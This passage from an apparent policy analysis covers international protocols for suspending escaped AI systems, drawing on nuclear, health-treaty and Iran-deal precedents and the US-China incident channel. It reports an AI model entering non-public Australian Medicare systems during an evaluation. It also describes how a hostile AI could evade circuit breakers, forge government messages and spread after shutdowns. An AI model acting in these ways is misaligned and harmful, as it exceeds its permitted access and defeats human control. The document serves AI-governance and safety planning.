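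*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, applies its criteria to ten real incidents and classifies five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The only loss-of-control incident, which involved strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent, was classified as an alert. That may be right, but the result depends heavily on the definition of "loss of control", which the paper identifies as one of the weakest.

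The framework defers to existing legal exemptions for military AI, so it excluded an incident involving military targeting. A runaway system on an army's servers might be excluded for the same reason. A protocol for emergency suspension should cover those servers, even if the host state insists on checking them with its own staff.

The threshold for an alert needs to be easy to test, because a duty officer may have to apply it in the middle of the night. Gomez and colleagues criticize the European Union's AI Act for using the infringement of fundamental rights as a trigger, because someone would have to decide which rights apply and what infringes them. Two governments could instead agree to send an alert whenever the same model is running without authorization in two countries or an operator's stop command fails twice in an hour.

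### Automatic triggers or case-by-case consent

If a threshold is clear enough, automated systems could act on it without waiting for a minister to decide. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic action for some losses of control but not others.

In an accidental loss of control, AI systems may react to one another so quickly that nobody can supervise them. Breaking the connection between them stops the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that are automatic, prepared in advance and easy to reset. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices collapse. In an adversarial loss of control, a system works against the people trying to stop it, and Gruetzemacher recommends escalatory measures. Officials would authorize each step separately, with harsher steps requiring approval at higher levels of government, and would keep each step in force until they had verified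 that the threat was gone.

Governments could install circuit breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, according to Gruetzemacher, while escalatory measures need the kind of authorization used for national security. But nobody may know at hour 0 whether an incident is accidental or adversarial. A hostile system that learned the breaker's threshold could stay just below it. The system or a rival government could also trip the breaker on purpose to disable the models defending a network.

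A badly set circuit breaker can make matters worse, as it did in China's stock market. In January 2016 regulators introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if a leading index fell by 5% and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The index hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators then abandoned the rule. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. AI companies might similarly rush to copy valuable models elsewhere if they saw an automatic shutdown coming, which would help the escaped system spread.

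Host governments could combine the two approaches by letting an automatic trigger isolate a data hall for a day and requiring a minister's consent for anything longer. The trigger would use the host's own monitors, so a foreign message alone could not set it off.

A short automatic step also makes false alarms affordable. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a real emergency in any year, and the trigger catches 90% of real emergencies but has a 10% chance of going off in a year without one. Only about 16% of alarms would be real. If each alarm closed the host's sites for two weeks at a cost of $15 billion, false alarms would cost about $1.5 billion a year on average. If each alarm led instead to a day of isolation at a fourteenth of the cost, they would cost about $100 million a year.

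Gruetzemacher adds that a circuit breaker should fail safe, disconnecting the system if someone compromises the breaker. Sabotaging the breaker would then be an easy way to take a host's data center offline. Backup services for hospitals and power grids would have to be ready before anyone installed such a device.

False alarms from governments need different treatment. Other states will be less likely to listen to a state that has already sent two mistaken warnings, but punishing mistakes would make every state slower to report. Gomez and colleagues point to international aviation rules, under which investigators examine near misses without assigning blame. An AI protocol could require the state that sent a false alarm to explain what went wrong and share the cost of the isolation, with no further penalty unless it had lied.

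### Messages and drills

An AI system that has spread through telecommunications networks might read, block or forge the governments' messages. A forged order to stand down could do as much damage as a forged alarm. A video call would be poor proof of identity because AI can imitate an official's face and voice.

The simplest protection is to exchange equipment and codes beforehand. Each side could keep dedicated terminals that have never been connected to the internet, with printed code sheets delivered by its embassy. A request would count only after the host had confirmed it over a second channel, and embassy staff could carry the evidence by hand if both channels failed. Hand delivery would be slow, but a few hours still fits within a 24-hour decision.

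The Moscow–Washington hotline, set up in 1963, is a useful model. It used teletype machines instead of telephones because written messages were less likely to be misunderstood, and operators tested it every hour.

Even when a communication line works, a message can fail to reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the crews of Russia's early-warning radars, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated before it became clear that the rocket was no threat.

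Regular drills would reveal such gaps. The IAEA tests whether national contact points respond, and it runs a full exercise based on a severe nuclear accident every few years. An AI drill could start with an unannounced test message and end with operators isolating one data hall, because a checklist can't show how long that takes or which users, such as hospitals, would lose their software. The drills should also include a forged alert.

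A participant in an AI exercise described an international shutdown that took months and failed. This is one anecdote about a game, so it is weak evidence of how often real attempts would fail.

### The 1986 nuclear accident conventions

Governments have agreed on advance protocols of this kind before. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. That September, the IAEA's members adopted two conventions setting out such protocols.

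The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to report any accident that could send significant radiation across a border. The state must "forthwith" give the time, location and nature of the accident to the IAEA and the states that may be affected. Each member also names a contact point available at all hours. States can choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, much as some AI rules exempt military systems.

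The Convention on Assistance lets a state ask for help after a nuclear accident, and other members must promptly say whether they can provide it. The state receiving help normally directs the work on its own territory. Letting a host's own operators carry out an AI suspension follows the same principle, although a reluctant host, unlike a country seeking help with a damaged reactor, may want to be left alone.

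The two conventions made reporting a normal duty, but neither obliges a state to shut down a reactor because its neighbors are worried. The duty was easier to accept because radiation is hard to hide and any country with reactors could have the next accident. A state can still stay silent. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that no government had reported. Olivier Masson and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it had probably come from a nuclear site in Russia's southern Urals, which Russia has denied.

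### The International Health Regulations and Omicron

The International Health Regulations, which took effect in their current form in 2007, have a broader set of triggers. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require a report to the World Health Organization (WHO). For other outbreaks, officials assess whether the event is serious, is unusual, could spread internationally, and could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment.

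The regulations are also meant to protect the country that reports. Other states should not restrict travel more than they need to, and a state that significantly interferes with traffic must give the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. But the WHO can't punish a government for ignoring these rules.

In November 2021, South Africa found out how weak this protection was. Its scientists identified a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, soon named Omicron, and the country reported it to the WHO on November 24. Britain announced a ban on flights the next day, and the European Union and the United States followed with restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its advanced genetic sequencing. Dutch officials soon found Omicron in samples taken on November 19 and 23, before South Africa had reported it. Britain removed South Africa from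 its travel "red list" in mid-December, and the United States lifted its restrictions at the end of the month.

The governments that imposed the bans could argue that they were buying time while they knew little about the variant. But the bans gave other countries a reason not to report the next one. A host that reported an escaped AI system could likewise see other countries cut its network links and move their business elsewhere.

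An AI protocol could make honest reporting less damaging to the host state by limiting how other states may respond. The protocol could let them block traffic from the affected sites but not from the whole country, and their restrictions could lapse after three days unless the joint technical team supported them. Prefunded payments could cover some of the host's losses in the meantime. These promises would be more convincing than the health rules if a state that broke them lost a deposit.

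### Two national cases from 2026

A breach in Australia shows what can happen without a working alert system. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

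This happened between two close allies, so rivalry does not explain the silence. A rule that applied only after confirmed harm might not have required a report. The incident would probably have triggered at least an alert under the criteria in Gomez and colleagues' framework, because it crossed a border and exposed a weakness that could affect other countries.

In the same month, the US Commerce Department issued an order restricting Anthropic's models. Washington did not need another government's consent because Anthropic is an American company. A host that agreed to an emergency suspension would also have to give orders to companies on its territory, and it should find out beforehand whether its laws allow that. The faster communication between governments needed in the Australian case would not give a host this legal authority.

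### The US–China channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up the communication part of a protocol. On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The proposal left out chip export controls, which probably made it easier to accept. Bessent told CNBC that he hoped to start discussing protocols so that the two sides shared an understanding of the main risks, including runaway AI agents.

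Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the channel during Xi's state visit that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described it as a channel for "AI-related incidents" and also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round due in November. The White House used nearly the same terms but called the technology "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

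On November 10, Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But EconoTimes reports that, as of November 17, the governments had not published who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side must do after an alert. It quotes Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

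Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, but the published accounts fill none of these gaps. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, while Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence". They agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention the incident channel. *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a separate meeting with Vladimir Putin that day produced no new agreement on advanced technology.

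The channel would give Washington the kind of link to Beijing that players in RAND's exercise wanted, but it would help only if the other side answered. In February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an AI emergency. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

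Even that may be difficult while the two governments are fighting over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule limiting Chinese companies' large-scale use of data centers abroad. But a list of duty officers and a threshold for calling them would fit on one page, and neither would require a concession on chips. The next opportunity to agree on them is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the two leaders should meet again, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

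## Which measures answer which motives

A host that wants its losses repaid needs a different offer from one that suspects a trick, and an offer that persuades one may put off the other. The table rates the six measures against the six motives for refusal. "Helps" means the measure weakens the motive, and each rating assumes the requesting state offers only that measure.

| Measure | Disbelief in the danger | Suspicion of a pretext | Economic cost | Fear of falling behind | Sovereignty and domestic politics | Wish to capture the system |
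|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint technical team | Helps | Helps | No effect | No effect | Helps | May backfire |
| Neutral inspection | No effect | May backfire | No effect | Helps | May backfire | No effect |
| Reciprocal suspension | Helps | Helps | No effect | Helps | Helps | No effect |
| Guarantees | No effect | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps | No effect |
| Compensation | No effect | May backfire | Helps | No effect | May backfire | No effect |
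| Advance protocol | Helps | Helps | Helps | No effect | Helps | May backfire |

Several of these ratings are debatable. A matching halt persuades a disbeliever only if halting is a sacrifice for the requesting state, which it may not be if that state is far ahead. Guarantees help with economic cost because a freeze on customer switching lets the host's companies keep their clients, though nobody compensates them for two weeks of lost sales. A big enough payment could outweigh a host's fear of falling behind but would not reduce it.

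Sovereignty is the hardest motive to rate. A joint team brings foreigners into the host's data centers, which some voters will resent, but it gives ministers a finding that their own experts signed. Neutral inspection also brings in foreigners, but the host's experts don't sign the finding.

No measure works reliably on a government that wants to capture the system. It may not be afraid of the requesting state or short of money, so reassurance and payment give it little reason to agree to a suspension.

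### How a measure can backfire

Inspections can make a state more afraid of sabotage. To confirm that a data center is off, inspectors have to learn where its power comes in and which cables connect it to the outside, which an attacker would also want to know.

Iran, for example, has kept IAEA inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The two countries attacked again in February 2026, and both times Iran was in talks with Washington, according to AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November Iran refused to discuss monitoring while under threat of attack. Iran also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and stressed that nobody should misuse what inspectors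 learn.

Iran may also have something to hide. Before the 2025 strikes it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly weapons grade, and the IAEA can't say where that uranium is now. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany have accused Iran of "stonewalling".

Payment can look like a bribe. If a minister accepts a rival's money, opponents will say the minister is selling the country's independence. A generous offer also arouses suspicion. A fund that pays every host the same published rate would weaken both objections, because nobody would have chosen the sum with a particular host in mind.

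A joint team can teach a would-be captor how the system works, because its experts would explain how the AI escaped, what tools it uses and how it avoids detection. An advance protocol carries a similar risk, since the evidence package helps the host's engineers find copies on their own machines. The requesting state can withhold the model's weights and describe only its behavior, but the risk remains because a host that finds a copy can keep it instead of deleting it.

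### Recalculating the host's decision

In the worked example, the skeptical host weighs a benefit of $10 billion against a cost of $45 billion. The table shows how different offers change these figures, first for a host that doesn't want to keep the system and then for one that values keeping it at $50 billion (V = 50). "Inspected reciprocity" means a matching halt that inspectors confirm, which cuts the chance that others exploit the pause from 0.3 to 0.05.

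| Offer | Benefit | Cost | Answer | Cost if V = 50 | Answer if V = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 45 | Refuses | 95 | Refuses |
| Compensation of 15 | 25 | 45 | Refuses | 95 | Refuses |
| Inspected reciprocity | 10 | 20 | Refuses | 70 | Refuses |
| Compensation and inspected reciprocity | 25 | 20 | Complies | 70 | Refuses |
| Joint finding of danger | 103 | 45 | Complies | 95 | Complies |
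| All three | 118 | 20 | Complies | 70 | Complies |

Compensation and inspected reciprocity each fail alone but succeed together, with only $5 billion to spare. The host would still refuse if inspectors exposed secrets worth more than that, if the payment made it suspicious enough to put the chance of exploitation above 10%, or if the payment made it less than half as confident that the danger was real.

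In this example, a joint finding has a much larger effect than cutting the chance of exploitation. The finding raises belief in the danger by about 46 percentage points, and each point is worth $2 billion to the host, for a total of about $92 billion. Each point cut from the chance of exploitation saves $1 billion, and that chance started at 30%, so eliminating it would save $30 billion.

But the requesting state can't guarantee that the team will find danger. Even if the danger is real, the team in the example has a 20% chance of missing it. The host's credence in the danger would then fall to about 1%, and the package that would have won it over would offer a benefit of 17 against a cost of 20. The requesting state could therefore lose an agreement it might have had without the team, unless it added another $3 billion.

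The joint finding barely succeeds for the host that wants to keep the system, with a benefit of about 103 against a cost of 95. If the host's experts learned enough from the team to raise the system's value from 50 to 58, the host would refuse.

These results assume that each measure changes only one term, which the backfires show is too simple. They also hold fixed the share of the harm that the host's shutdown would avert. If another host refused and that share fell from 0.2 to 0.1, a joint finding would be worth about 51, which would still persuade the ordinary host but fall far short of persuading the one that wants the system.

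### The 2013 interim deal with Iran

Iran's interim nuclear deal with six powers in November 2013 combined several of these measures. In the *Joint Plan of Action* (E3+3 and Iran, 2013), Iran promised the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that it would not enrich uranium above 5% for six months. (Power plants use uranium enriched to about 5%, and weapons use about 90%.) It also agreed not to install more centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to stop important work on a reactor at Arak. In return, the six powers suspended some sanctions and promised no new nuclear-related sanctions. The deal was renewable by mutual consent.

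Iran also had to dilute half of its most worrying material, 209.1 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20%, and turn the rest into an oxide. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, notes that 240 to 250 kilograms of such gas would have been enough for one bomb after further enrichment.

The IAEA checked Iran's compliance. According to the US government summary in USIP's *White House* (2014), inspectors got daily access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, which they had previously visited every few weeks. They could also visit Arak at least monthly and got managed access to the centrifuge workshops. The IAEA's director general told its board that verification in Iran would require nearly twice as many staff.

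The powers released $4.2 billion of Iran's own frozen money in eight instalments, six of $550 million and two of $450 million. The two smaller ones depended on Iran's progress in diluting its uranium, and the final $550 million came only on day 180, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had kept all its commitments. About $100 billion of Iran's foreign holdings stayed blocked or restricted. According to US officials cited in the Los Angeles Times article *First phase of Iran deal appears near*, sanctions relief would stop if Iran broke the terms, but the deal would not necessarily end.

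Gary Samore, a former White House official, explains the logic of this schedule in the Belfer Center's *All in the timing* (2014). Both sides took the easily reversible steps at once, such as disconnecting centrifuges and suspending sanctions on petrochemicals. They traded the irreversible steps, diluting uranium and releasing cash, a little at a time. Either side could stop at any point without having given up all its bargaining power.

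Iran largely kept its side of the deal. In August 2014 the IAEA's *Status of Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2014) confirmed that Iran had kept to the enrichment limit, carried out the dilution and allowed daily access. That November the agency reported that Iran had fed uranium gas into a new type of centrifuge, the IR-5. Iran said the deal allowed this as research, while the United States called the wording ambiguous. Iran agreed to stop, and the deal continued. The two sides extended it twice and in 2015 replaced it with the longer agreement that Trump later abandoned.

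The deal left the hardest questions for later. Rauf writes in *Iran's nuclear programme and international concerns* that inspectors still could not establish whether Iran had once worked on a bomb, or give credible assurance that it had no undeclared nuclear material. Iran had not let them into a suspect building at Parchin. The deal also left the permanent size of Iran's enrichment program to the final agreement.

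The wording respected Iran's sovereignty by describing each side's steps as "voluntary measures" and having Iran "announce" what it would not do. An AI host could similarly announce a suspension as its own decision. The payments also looked less like a bribe because the money already belonged to Iran. It's hard to tell how much any of this mattered, since Iran had also elected a new president, Hassan Rouhani, who wanted a deal, and sanctions had badly hurt its economy.

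The analogy with an AI emergency is weakest on speed. The deal took effect 57 days after the two sides signed it, long enough for four consecutive two-week suspensions. The first payment came 12 days later, and the inspectors already had years of experience at the main sites.

Uranium is also much easier to count than copies of an AI model. The IAEA accounted for all of Iran's 20% gas, including the tenth of a kilogram that inspectors had taken as samples, but copying a model removes nothing from the original machine. The deal also let Iran continue centrifuge research, while research during an AI suspension might be what the other side fears. The AI case should be easier in one respect, because an escaped AI system threatens its host too, whereas Iran's centrifuges were no danger to Iran.

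Samore's distinction could still work on a shorter timetable. On the first day, the host could cut the power, which is easy to restore, while the requesting state halted its own systems. The two states could then trade steps that neither can undo, such as deleting copies and releasing money. Compensation of $15 billion spread over 14 days is about $1.1 billion a day, payable each day that inspectors confirm the machines are still off.

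### Finding out why a host refuses

A host may have reasons to hide its motive. A government that wants to keep the system can claim to doubt the evidence, and one that would settle for money may object on grounds of sovereignty to get a larger payment. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is consistent with both a fear of spying and a wish to hide uranium, and its official statements can't show which matters more.

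A requesting state can often learn more about a host's motives from which offers it accepts or rejects. A host that sincerely doubts the danger should want to see the evidence. If it rejects a joint team to examine that evidence, even one that would work only on the requesting state's machines, disbelief is probably not its main objection. A host worried about cost should become more flexible once somebody offers to pay, while one that fears falling behind will want to know which of its rivals' laboratories would close.

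The requesting state could test whether the host wants to keep the system for itself by asking it to delete every copy in front of witnesses. An honest host would lose very little by agreeing. Suppose that 20% of reluctant hosts want to keep the system, and that 70% of those would refuse the request, compared with 10% of the others. A refusal then raises the chance that the host wants to keep the system from 20% to about 64%, and an acceptance lowers it to about 8%. Some risk remains after an acceptance because a host could agree and hide a copy. The host's handling of the machines is also evidence. A government that dismisses the warning but moves the affected servers to a military base probably believes more of it than it admits.

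Changing objections are harder to interpret. A host that objects to the cost one day and to the inspectors the next may be stalling, or its finance minister may have agreed, leaving only the defense minister opposed.

If time allowed, the requesting state could begin with offers that require little of the host and help show why the host is reluctant. It could send the evidence, halt its own systems and invite inspectors to its own sites before asking to enter the host's. It would offer payment later, when a smaller sum would be enough, and make threats last, if at all.

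The requesting state may not have time to make offers one at a time after a system escapes. If the share of harm that a shutdown could avert halved every two days, spending four days this way would cut the value of a joint finding from $103 billion to about $26 billion, well below the cost of suspending. The state should therefore probably present most of its offers together as a menu and watch what the host picks. It can leave the payment at a modest published rate and keep threats off the menu until it has some evidence that the host wants the system for itself.

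### The case for pressure

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that states will restrain themselves unless someone can force them to. They argue that militaries want the dangerous capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and that each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They describe a scheme of deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals could start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centers or wider hostilities.

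The threat would also give states leverage to demand inspections, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Inspections could show which data centers merely serve consumers, so that rivals would leave those alone. In an emergency, a requesting state might similarly tell a host that if it doesn't shut down the affected site, someone else will disable it.

Besides its chip and import bans, the MIRI Technical Governance Team would use sanctions and visa bans against states that stayed outside its proposed treaty. If a state still moved toward superintelligence, members could attack its computer networks and then seize or disable its chips. MIRI's team points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade with the United States or China. This gives the two leverage over most of the countries that have the chips, though much less over each other.

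MIRI's team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how to deal with holdouts, but neither is very encouraging. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. In Iran, bombing destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants and left inspectors unable to find the uranium. An attack on a data center could likewise destroy the building without showing whether anyone had kept a copy of the model.

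Supporters of pressure can make a better case from the 2013 deal. By mid-2013, Iran's oil exports had fallen to roughly a third of their level two years earlier, according to the Arms Control Association. Without that pressure, Iran would have had less reason to bargain. But sanctions took years to do this, and the powers also offered relief that Iran could see arriving each month.

Pressure makes most sense against a host that wants to capture the system, because reassurance has little effect on it. Pressure may also suit a host that would comply anyway but is holding out for more money. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* describes threats as widely useful for getting a better deal when both sides prefer a range of outcomes to war, and assurances as necessary only when war would occur without them. A host that refuses out of fear is closer to the case where assurances are necessary.

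The main reply is that threats confirm a suspicious host's fears, as Pauly's assurance dilemma predicts. The force of a threat can be written as

force = penalty × (chance of punishment if the host refuses − chance of punishment if it complies)

Suppose a host values the system at 50 and is $45 billion short of accepting the package of compensation and inspected reciprocity. The requesting state threatens sanctions that would cost the host $90 billion. If the host expects a 70% chance of sanctions if it refuses and 10% if it complies, complying reduces its expected loss by 0.6 × 90 = $54 billion. This exceeds the shortfall, so the host complies. Now suppose the requesting state drafts the sanctions and moves warships to look more serious. The host now expects a 90% chance of sanctions if it refuses, but it also decides that the requesting state wants to hurt it whatever it does, and expects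 a 60% chance if it complies. Complying now reduces its expected loss by only $27 billion, so the host refuses.

Powerful states are especially prone to this mistake. Pauly cites research in which stronger states got what they demanded only 36% of the time, and counts about 13 times as many threats as assurances in US national security strategies since 1987. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* adds that a target's trust in an assurance depends on the other state's power and reputation for restraint.

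In the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly distinguishes between convincing another state that you mean it no harm and promising not to harm it if it complies. Once a state has threatened another, for example with sabotage, it can offer only the conditional promise. That may be enough for a host that wants the system, but probably not for one that already considers the emergency a trick.

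Sabotage has further dangers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. In an emergency, the host might also not know whether its rival or the escaped AI had attacked its data center.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence through sabotage works only if states believe their rivals will attack and can do enough damage. They expect better chips and algorithms to make any such arrangement temporary. They acknowledge that it could still allow more time for safety research, and that an unrestrained race also risks war.

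### When one holdout matters

The requesting state may not need a host's consent if that host has few AI chips. MIRI's team argues that holdouts without AI chips can't cause many of the problems they otherwise could, because they can't train frontier models in a reasonable time or run existing ones at a competitive price. This argument applies better to a long ban on superintelligence than to an emergency, because an escaped AI system can keep running without being profitable.

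Suppose a system is running on 100,000 chips and every state but one shuts it down. When those states restart their machines, the surviving copies spread again, doubling the number of chips they use every two days. The table shows how long the system would take to return to 100,000 chips.

| Chips still running in the holdout | Share of the original | Days to regain 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 7 |
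| 1,000 | 1% | 13 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 16 | 0.016% | 25 |

The system recovers only 18 days later with 16 chips in a holdout state than with 10,000, so even a very small holdout can undo the suspension if the other states just wait and restart. They have to use the two weeks to repair the flaws that let the system in and to block traffic from the holdout. If they succeed, a few surviving copies may do little harm. But with 10,000 chips, the system could run many more copies to look for new flaws, and the repairs might not last.

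A major power is a more serious holdout because it can also change other states' decisions. If China or the United States kept its laboratories running, other hosts would again expect someone to exploit the pause. If that chance rose from 5% back to 30%, the successful package would offer a benefit of 25 against a cost of 45. MIRI's team similarly warns that states with their own chips may abandon an agreement and join the race if they doubt that anyone can stop a holdout. A small country with a few hundred chips is unlikely to provoke that response.

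Cutting off a holdout's supply of new chips would make no difference within two weeks, since the chips it already has will run for years. Blocking its network traffic would take effect much sooner, but might cut off its banks and hospitals, and a capable AI system could route its messages through a third country. The requesting state should probably reserve its most generous terms for the major powers and offer smaller hosts a standard package. Meanwhile, it could ask network operators to prepare to isolate any affected site that stayed on.
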